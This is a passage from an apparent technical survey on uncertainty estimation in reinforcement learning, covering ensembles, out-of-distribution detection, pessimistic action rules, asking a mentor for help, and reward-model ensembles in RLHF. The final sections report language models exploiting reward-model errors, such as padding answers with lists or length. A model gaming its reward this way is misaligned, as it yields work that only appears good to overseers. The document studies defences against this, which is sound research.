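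The AUC also depends on which states the tester counts as unfamiliar. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses states made entirely of noise, which are probably easier to spot than readings from a slightly faulty sensor. It also checks whether uncertainty grows as the disturbance gets worse. An agent that generalises correctly can know the value of a state it has never visited, but the AUC counts its justified confidence as a mistake.

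An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives a 90% range for each value, the ranges should contain the true value 90% of the time. Raw disagreement between ensemble members need not match any such frequency. *UNIQ* (2026), a method for offline reinforcement learning, rescales this disagreement because its typical size depends on the task. An agent can also be well calibrated on average but overconfident in unfamiliar states. If 80% of test states are familiar and their ranges always contain the true value, while the ranges for the other 20% contain it only half the time, overall coverage is still exactly 90%.

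An agent's uncertainty can also track the amount of data while its value estimates stay wrong. When Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested DEVOTE on a simulated pole, its uncertainty fell where data were plentiful, but its value estimates were still poor in parts of the rarely visited regions.

### Joint predictions and the two coins

All these measures score one prediction at a time, which can hide the difference between ignorance and chance. For example, one coin might be fair, while another always lands on the same unknown side, with heads and tails equally likely. Both have a 1/2 probability of landing heads on the next toss, but the probability of ten heads in a row is 1/1,024 for the fair coin and 1/2 for the other. The probability of a single outcome is a marginal prediction, and the probability of several outcomes together is a joint prediction. Only the joint prediction shows that one toss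 of the second coin would reveal the result of every later toss.

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) shows why decisions depend on this difference. In one example, a service recommends two of four films to a viewer who is equally likely to be either of two types. The table gives the probability that the viewer enjoys each film.

| Film | First type of viewer | Second type of viewer | Average |
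|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

A service that looks only at the averages recommends C and D, and either type of viewer dislikes both about 13% of the time. A and B have lower averages, but the viewer will almost certainly enjoy one of them.

The same problem affects exploration. For example, a bandit might have 100 options, where 99 give a reward of 1 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin and the last always gives 1 or always gives 0. All 100 options have the same marginal prediction, so an agent that uses only the marginals can't pick out the last one. It needs about 50 tries on average to reach that option, even if it never repeats one. Exact Thompson sampling draws a success rate of 1 for the last option half the time, so it tries that option within two steps on average.

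Wen and colleagues also prove that good joint predictions are enough for a bandit with K options and success-or-failure rewards. Their agent imagines τ outcomes for every option, infers success rates from them and takes the option with the highest rate. If the KL divergence between its joint predictions and the exact ones is at most ε on average, its regret over T steps is at most

√(½ K T log K) + ( K/√(2τ) + √(2ε) ) T

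The first term is the usual bound for exact Thompson sampling. The second is the additional regret from imperfect prediction, and it grows linearly with the number of steps. With ten options, K/√(2τ) falls to 0.1 only when the agent predicts 5,000 outcomes jointly, so the theorem establishes the principle but does not determine how many outcomes a practical test should include.

Joint information matters even for an agent that only has to predict the next outcome. An agent that has stored only "probability of heads 1/2" about a coin can't tell whether the first head should raise that probability to 1 or leave it at 1/2. Wen and colleagues prove that an agent that updates as data arrive must retain nearly everything its data reveal about future outcomes taken together to keep its next predictions close to the best possible.

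The experimental evidence comes mainly from *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks*, which scored six network designs on artificial classification problems and then used them to explore. In a bandit with 1,000 options, performance correlated with the quality of joint predictions over ten labels (0.73) but not with the quality of marginal predictions (−0.01). The pattern was similar on bsuite. The near-zero correlation may exaggerate the difference, because tuning had made most of the designs about equally good at marginal prediction, leaving little variation to correlate with performance. The bandit's rewards also came from the same kind of random network as the classification problems, though this was not true of the bsuite tasks.

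Wen and colleagues cite an opposing claim by Wang and colleagues, also from 2021, that joint scores add little to marginal ones in practice. In *The Neural Testbed*, however, agents differed clearly only on joint predictions.

### Exploration and warnings need different things

To explore well, an agent needs its value estimates to disagree somewhere useful, but they can warn of its errors only if they disagree wherever it is wrong. In the 2016 paper, Osband and colleagues expect Bootstrapped DQN to explore well as long as its sampled values are optimistic often enough, or at least as spread out as the correct posterior.

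An agent with an ensemble of ten members can explore well without knowing what it does not know. Suppose it follows one randomly chosen member in each episode and can enter any of three rooms. The first room is worth 0.5, and all ten members value it correctly. The second is worth 1, but only three members value it at 1, while the others value it at 0. The agent therefore enters it in 30% of episodes and soon learns its value. The third is worth −5, and all ten members value it at −1. The agent never enters this room, so the error does not reduce its reward, and it explores very well. But if a fault puts the agent there, all ten members will agree on a value that is 4 too high.

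An agent can also have good uncertainty estimates and still explore badly. Osband and colleagues concluded this from the 2016 chain experiments, where agents that switched ensemble members at every step failed.

Once an exploring agent has found the best policy, it also no longer needs the ensemble to disagree about states that policy avoids, whereas a warning signal depends on that disagreement for as long as the agent is in use. A good score on Deep Sea is therefore very weak evidence that the same ensemble would work as a warning signal.

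### Disagreement can collapse in large networks

Disagreement between networks may become a weaker signal of uncertainty as the networks grow. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, first demonstrates this with groups of networks. If each ensemble member is the average of M independently trained networks, individual differences cancel within the group, and the standard deviation between groups falls by a factor of √M. With 64 networks per group, it falls to an eighth, even with no additional data. In a small regression problem with four data points, disagreement between groups nearly vanished even far from the data.

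For classifiers, Kirsch measures disagreement by mutual information, which is the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction minus the average entropy of its members' predictions. The mutual information is one bit if half the members are certain that an image shows a cat and the other half are certain it shows a dog, and zero if every member gives each answer a probability of 1/2. These cases correspond to the two coins.

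Kirsch then took 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and divided them into groups, ranging from 24 groups of one to two groups of 12. Photographs of house numbers served as the unfamiliar inputs. As group size increased, the mutual information on those photographs fell and the AUC slowly declined.

Kirsch also found a similar effect as single networks get wider. In ensembles of ten small networks trained to read handwritten digits, widening the hidden layers reduced disagreement on both digits and unfamiliar pictures of clothes, while accuracy stayed the same. The AUC rose slightly because the images kept roughly the same ranking by disagreement. However, a threshold chosen for the narrow networks could have stopped flagging unfamiliar images in the wider ones. Fellaji and Pennerath, whose 2024 experiments Kirsch reproduced, found the same mild result on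 digits but a significant fall in detection on CIFAR-10.

Kirsch suggests that disagreement is lost because a wide network averages over many internal parts, much as an ensemble averages over its members. Extracting ten different subnetworks from a single wide digit classifier recovered much of the lost disagreement. However, the subnetworks were still worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the original network's entropy, and similar tests on large pretrained vision models gave mixed results. Kirsch acknowledges that these experiments do not prove the explanation.

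Kirsch also relies on a theory in which infinitely wide networks all learn the same function whatever their initial weights, but this holds only for some ways of setting those weights. If the initial random outputs stay the same size as the networks widen, the trained networks still differ away from the data. The equivalence that Zanger and colleagues proved between a single network's error and an ensemble's variance depends on these differences.

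None of these experiments trained value networks by temporal-difference learning or added fixed prior functions, so it is uncertain how far the collapse extends to deep exploration agents. *UNIQ* still describes ensemble spread as a reliable proxy for epistemic uncertainty, but it relies on studies that did not examine the effect of increasing width. Anyone who enlarges a network should measure ensemble disagreement again and reset any threshold based on it.

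### What happens when the environment changes

Some studies find that value uncertainty can be used to detect out-of-distribution situations. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), higher uncertainty was associated with lower returns in modified environments. In later tests, results varied widely between tasks.

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on three standard tasks, then altered the physics or corrupted the images and tested detectors on the versions where the agents failed. Their ensemble used the spread of its action values to detect these changes. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, it reached an average AUC of 0.88 when the pole was four times as long and 0.77 when gravity was ten times as strong. On Pendulum, a swing-up task,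 its averages were only 0.60 and 0.57. They built 90 altered versions of CartPole but list ensemble scores for only these two, so its average over all the versions may well be lower.

The results on the video game Pong are more worrying because the ensemble became worse at detecting some faults as they grew more severe. Its best AUC rose as random noise in the image increased, but fell from 0.91 to 0.84 as blur got worse and from 0.82 to 0.63 as the image became more coarsely pixelated.

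*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) separates cases where the agent reaches a state it rarely saw in training from cases where the environment has changed but its states still look the same. Other tests often mix the two. The paper compares a detector that uses dropout to estimate value uncertainty with its own detector, which learns which state normally follows each state and raises an alarm when the actual next state is surprising. The table gives AUCs.

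| Environment | Value uncertainty, rarely visited states | Value uncertainty, changed physics | Transition detector, changed physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Four-legged robot | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Pendulum | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| CartPole | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

These figures come from dropout, so an ensemble might do better. But every detector of this kind has the same limitation, because value disagreement depends only on the network's current input. If a pole leans by five degrees, each ensemble member gives the same value whether gravity is normal or doubled, so the disagreement between members is also the same. Disagreement can rise only after the changed physics has led the agent into unusual states. On the four-legged robot, the detector's average uncertainty was lower after the change than before it.

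Predicting the next state helps an agent detect sudden disturbances, but this method can miss noise that becomes correlated over time. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) tested a detector that compares an ensemble's predictions of the next state with what happens. It reached AUCs of 0.90 to 1.00 on severe, sudden disturbances in CartPole. They then trained agents with noise that was independent from step to step, and later correlated the noise over time without making it larger, much as dirt on a camera lens causes the same error repeatedly. The detector's average AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.59 across three groups of tests. A detector that examined ten steps at a time did best in 30 of 32 such settings, but it was worse at catching severe disturbances in CartPole.

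In a newer comparison, *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors against nine kinds of disturbance in a lunar-landing task. Several detectors reliably caught corrupted observations and sudden changes of regime, but delayed observations and changes in the effects of actions remained difficult to detect. One detector used disagreement between bootstrapped models, which Mittag and colleagues describe as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, not a complete measure of whether something is wrong.

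### Hypotheses missing from the model

A better approximation to the posterior would not remove this blind spot. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero whatever the data. If the truth is not among the hypotheses, the posterior usually concentrates on the false ones that fit the data best, and the agent becomes confident in them.

A coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails shows how this happens. Suppose an agent assumes that tosses are independent and that only the bias is unknown. After 1,000 tosses it has seen 500 heads and 500 tails, and its posterior for the bias centres on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.016. This narrow posterior suggests there is almost nothing left to learn, yet the agent gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss, when the outcome is certain. More data would narrow the posterior further without correcting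 this prediction. The correlated noise in the tests by Nasvytis and colleagues violates the same kind of assumption.

A deep agent's value functions describe what actions are worth in the environment that produced the training data. Prashant and colleagues call the belief that this environment represents the real one the "invariance assumption" of learning. The ensemble members do not differ over whether, for example, gravity has doubled since yesterday. The builder could train the agent under many strengths of gravity and let it infer the current one, but this covers only the changes the builder thought to include.

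Setting aside 1% of the prior for "something else" does not solve the problem either. To update that 1%, the agent needs to know how probable its observations would be if something else were true, and a hypothesis with no content does not specify that probability.

Even a perfect score on joint predictions would also mean only that the agent matches the exact posterior, which is limited to the hypotheses in the prior. Wen and colleagues show that, as the number of jointly predicted outcomes grows, the prediction error approaches the divergence between the exact posterior over environments and the agent's own. This result requires the agent's distribution to include every environment that the exact posterior allows, and a finite ensemble often does not.

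A builder can still look for signs that every hypothesis is wrong. In 1,000 independent tosses of a fair coin, the result should change from one toss to the next about 500 times, with a standard deviation of about 16. A coin that alternates between heads and tails changes 999 times, which is enough to reject the whole model without naming a replacement. The transition detector of Prashant and colleagues similarly sets its threshold from the errors it makes in the training environment. Data from normal operation can fix only the detector's false alarm rate, not the detection rate they describe it as guaranteeing. The detection rate depends on the change. For example, a check that counts heads would miss the alternating coin.

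## Choosing what the agent does when it is uncertain

Even with an accurate posterior, the agent still needs a rule for choosing actions. Suppose five ensemble members estimate the value of a risky action at 10, 9, 11, 10 and −40, and the agent knows that a safe action is worth 5. Every rule in the table uses these five estimates.

| How the agent scores the risky action | Score | How often it takes the action |
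|---|---|---|
| Highest value | 11 | Always |
| One value at random (Thompson sampling) | 10, 9, 11, 10 or −40 | In 80% of episodes |
| Median | 10 | Always |
| Average | 0 | Never |
| Average minus one standard deviation | −20 | Never |
| Lowest value | −40 | Never |

Thompson sampling does not account for the size of the possible loss. It chooses each action as often as the share of members that prefer it, so it would still take the risky action in 80% of episodes if the fifth member valued it at −4,000.

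A single formula covers several of these rules. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive it for reward models, where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original language model:

pessimistic score = −β log( average of e^(−r/β) )

Removing both minus signs gives an optimistic score. When β is large, both scores are close to the average. As β shrinks, the pessimistic score approaches the lowest value and the optimistic score approaches the highest. At β = 10, the five values above give a pessimistic score of −24 and an optimistic score of 7.8, so changing the signs is enough to change whether the agent prefers the risky action to the safe one.

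### Why trial and error assumes that mistakes can be undone

Suppose each of the five values is equally likely to be right, and trying the risky action once reveals which one is. That first try earns 5 less than the safe action on average. If the environment then resets, the agent can keep the risky action when it is worth about 10 and drop it otherwise. This earns an average of 4 more per episode than always taking the safe action, which makes up for the initial loss after two more episodes. But if the bad outcome is permanent and gives a reward of −40 in every later episode too, an agent that tries the risky action averages 0 per episode from then on, which is 5 less than the safe action.

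Exploring more slowly delays the first try of the risky action but doesn't make it safer. An agent that tried the action a tenth as often would take about 12 episodes to first try it instead of one or two, but that try would still have a 20% chance of disaster. Only information from another source can reduce that chance.

The regret bounds for PSRL and RLSVI avoid the problem because the environment resets after every episode, so no mistake can lose more than one episode's reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem without resets, called "Heaven or Hell", in which one untried action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. To guarantee anything, a theorist has to assume that mistakes are recoverable, that the agent has prior knowledge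 of what is safe, or that it can get help.

The first assumption can be hard to spot. Some guarantees compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current position. By that standard, an agent in Hell counts as a success, since all its actions are equally bad.

Thompson sampling has a guarantee of this kind in very general environments. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that, for an agent with such a guarantee, any event it has regular opportunities to cause will eventually happen, unless those opportunities stop arising. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated.

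The theorem concerns idealised agents that are guaranteed to perform well in every computable environment. The proof shows that such an agent must keep trying everything. If it gave up on some course of action, its data couldn't rule out that one more try would lead to maximal reward forever, and the guarantee has to hold in environments where that is true. The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no such reward. A deep ensemble lacks this guarantee and may well stop exploring. A fully Bayesian agent may also stop, because it can conclude that further exploration is not worth the risk.

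### Acting on a pessimistic estimate

A pessimistic agent scores each action near the bottom of its plausible range. One reason to do so is that a policy that searches for high predicted returns will find the places where a learned model is too favourable (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The book suggests planning conservatively where an ensemble of models disagrees, looking fewer steps ahead, or collecting more real data.

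*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives the most ambitious guarantee. Its agent ranks its models of the environment by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a chosen share c of the posterior. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. In the five-member example, with equal weights and c = 0.75, four members are enough. If the fifth member is the one left out, the worst remaining value is 9 and the agent takes the risky action. At c = 0.8 or above, the agent keeps all five and declines the risky action.

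The agent has a mentor, a person or a trusted policy that can act in its place. The agent decides when to defer by posterior sampling: it draws one model of the environment and one of the mentor, then calculates the value the mentor would achieve under those models. If this exceeds the agent's own pessimistic value by more than a random margin, the mentor acts. The agent also defers whenever its best pessimistic value is zero, the lowest possible.

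Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before, even if its designers never thought of the event. For any such event, imagine a copy of the true environment in which the event reduces all later rewards to zero. The copy predicts exactly the same data as the truth until the event happens, so experience never favours the truth over the copy. As long as the copy is among the models the agent considers, any plan that causes the event at once has a worst-case value of zero. The probability that the agent ever causes the event first is at most

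(1 − c) / w

where w is the copy's prior probability. If w is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires c = 0.99999999.

The theorem assumes that the prior includes the true environment and all the relevant copies, and that real rewards stay above some positive minimum. If the prior also includes the mentor's policy, the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and its rate of deferring falls to zero. The proof does not show how long that takes. Calculating the posterior is infeasible except for very simple sets of models.

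A small ensemble is a poor substitute for the full posterior because it usually misses unlikely hypotheses. Taking the lowest of its members' value estimates does not protect the agent from a danger that no member represents.

The main objection to pessimism is that it can stop the agent from learning. An agent that uses the lowest value never takes the risky action, so it never collects the data that would correct the fifth member's estimate. If the other four are right, the agent loses about 5 per episode indefinitely. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative training on fixed data can make a reasoning model exploit errors in its reward more when it later learns online.

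### Asking for help

An expert who knew the risky action's reward would take that action in the four cases out of five where the reward is about 10, and choose the safe action otherwise. Asking the expert would therefore raise the episode's expected reward from 5 to 9. The question is whether the agent can eventually stop asking.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that an agent that can only rarely ask for help cannot, in general, avoid catastrophe. They divide the inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a tiny risk of catastrophe, and asking about one section gives the agent no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, the agent may ask 1,000 questions in a million steps, and a wrong action carries an average risk of 0.000025. The agent has to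 guess in at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. Its chance of getting through all million steps without a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, even though a perfectly safe policy exists.

The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn in the absence of danger. Plaut, Zhu and Russell give an algorithm for this case. As the number of steps grows, its total risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's and the share of steps on which it queries the mentor both fall towards zero. The algorithm learns to predict the mentor's actions, partly from occasional random queries. Before it takes a predicted action, it looks for a similar input where the mentor chose that action, and it asks the mentor if it finds none close enough.

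The 2025 paper extends this approach to agents that must also earn reward in an environment without resets. Its bounds on regret and queries both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) for T steps, up to constant and logarithmic factors, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring those factors, the query bound would allow about 32,000 queries in a million steps with one dimension, 100,000 with two and 530,000 with ten. With ten dimensions, the bound would fall to one query per ten steps only after 10^22 steps.

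The guarantee also requires that the mentor's action in one state is nearly as good in similar states, and that the agent sees the whole state and measures similarity perfectly. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

Small experiments are more encouraging about how often an agent needs to ask for help. Cohen and colleagues tested several agents on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. Rewards lay at least five moves from the start, and a path through four untested cells avoids every trap only 41% of the time. Their agent left exploration to a mentor that knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random, and it asked for help more often when it expected to learn more from the mentor. Over 20 runs, it did better than both Thompson sampling and the mentor, and the mentor acted on only about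 7% of steps.

A deep agent can ask for help when its ensemble members disagree. This rule takes much less computation than an exact posterior, but none of these theorems covers it. The agent would not ask when all the members make the same mistake. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) gives an example from driving, in which an ensemble trained to predict the next observation may agree about the visible road while another car is hidden from view.

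The agent may also ask a human when no fact is missing. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), a study of content moderation by several AI agents, points out that the agents may disagree because they weigh competing values differently. A human can still settle such a case, but the answer is a decision about which values matter more, and another person might have decided differently.

An agent can also learn which states are irreversible. In *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022), a simulated robot learns to avoid states it can't recover from, such as having pushed an object off the table, and calls for help if it enters one. It needed fewer interventions than robots trained with earlier methods. However, it learns which states to avoid by getting stuck in them, so the method suits mistakes that a person can fix.

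When the agent is uncertain, having a human mentor choose the action is safer than relying on the mentor to veto the agent's choice. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who would never carry out a dangerous sequence of actions might still fail to recognise it in time to stop the agent.

### Scoring answers with several reward models

Language models can exploit errors in the reward models used to train them, which is known as reward hacking. The usual defence is to use an ensemble of reward models and combine their scores with one of the cautious rules. An answer that one model overrates then gets a low combined score if the other models score it lower.

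Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* with five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgement, and in some tests they flipped 25% of the training labels to simulate disagreement between people. They compared using the five models' average score, their lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

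When the language model returned the best-scoring of up to 12,500 answers, all three rules improved the final result by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With a single reward model, the true quality of the chosen answer eventually fell as the number of candidates grew. The two cautious rules prevented this decline, but averaging did not when labels were noisy. When the language model was trained by reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

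Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using real human preferences. They trained 25 reward models for each task and size, from five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each. The models were about equally accurate on familiar data but disagreed about the answers that a language model produced after training against one of them. In a summarisation task, picking the best of many candidates beat the original model's summary at these rates:

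| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five models from the same pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five models from different pretraining runs | 90% |

Both ensembles used the average score, which usually did as well as the more cautious rules or better. The lowest score was generally worse.

Even the more diverse ensemble did not stop reward hacking. After training for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the source, but when the goal was factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. Every ensemble member rewarded these patterns, so even the lowest score was high. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from their training data, and that dropout and epistemic neural networks may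 do the same.

Combining the scores can also go wrong because comparisons train a reward model only on the difference between its scores for two answers to the same prompt. One member may therefore score every answer to a prompt 100 points lower than the others do, and the lowest score would then always come from that member. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with a small penalty that keeps each pair's scores close to zero.

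Ensembles are still the most common way to measure a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), and much of the later work reduces the compute they need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three output heads on one shared network did about as well as three separate reward models. But members that share a network are more likely to share errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which members with their own small adjustments throughout the network resisted reward hacking better than members with only separate output layers.

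A penalty based on distance can catch some errors that all members of an ensemble share. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers whose internal features are unusual for the original fine-tuned model. Such an answer can lose points even if every reward model scores it highly, but unusually good answers lose points too.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers the reward when the models disagree with each other or the human raters do. This is reasonable if the aim is to avoid controversial behaviour, but more training data would not remove the discount caused by disagreement among raters.

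### Combining learning with caution

**Exploring in simulation.** The agent can follow sampled value functions in a simulator and use a pessimistic rule in the real world. A robot that needs a minute per episode would take a week to run 10,000 episodes, while a simulator running 1,000 episodes a second would take ten seconds. Training in the simulator can correct the fifth member's estimate of −40 only if the simulator includes whatever would cause the loss. The agent also has to relearn anything the simulator gets wrong, and its ensemble may not disagree about these errors, because every member learned from the same simulator. Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet situations that its training did not include.

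Cohen and colleagues describe methods that set limits beforehand, allowing only actions from which the agent can probably return, or only states similar to those it has already seen. Under the first limit, the agent never finds out what lies beyond a one-way door, however valuable it is. Under the second, the agent extends the known region gradually. If it may go only one cell further in each episode, it needs at least 100 episodes to reach a reward 100 cells away, even if the whole route is harmless.

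Plaut and colleagues discuss two algorithms that provably satisfy safety constraints the agent doesn't know at first. Both assume that the agent starts with a policy that is safe by some margin, that the environment resets periodically, and that the agent can observe how unsafe each action was. A surgical robot might start with such a policy but work in an environment that doesn't reset periodically.

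**Sampling within a limit.** A builder can also let the agent use Thompson sampling only among actions whose lowest estimated value is above a threshold, and have it ask a human about the rest. With a threshold of −10, the agent in the example would ask about the risky action before trying it. One correct answer would let it avoid both losing 5 per episode through excessive caution and running a 20% risk of disaster. It would explore the other actions without asking. This method has not been proved to work, and it fails if no ensemble member represents the danger.

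Each of these arrangements slows the agent down less if it knows more at the start. Plaut and colleagues expect that an agent given a set of recorded demonstrations at the start would ask far fewer questions, because it would no longer have to cover the whole range of states by asking.
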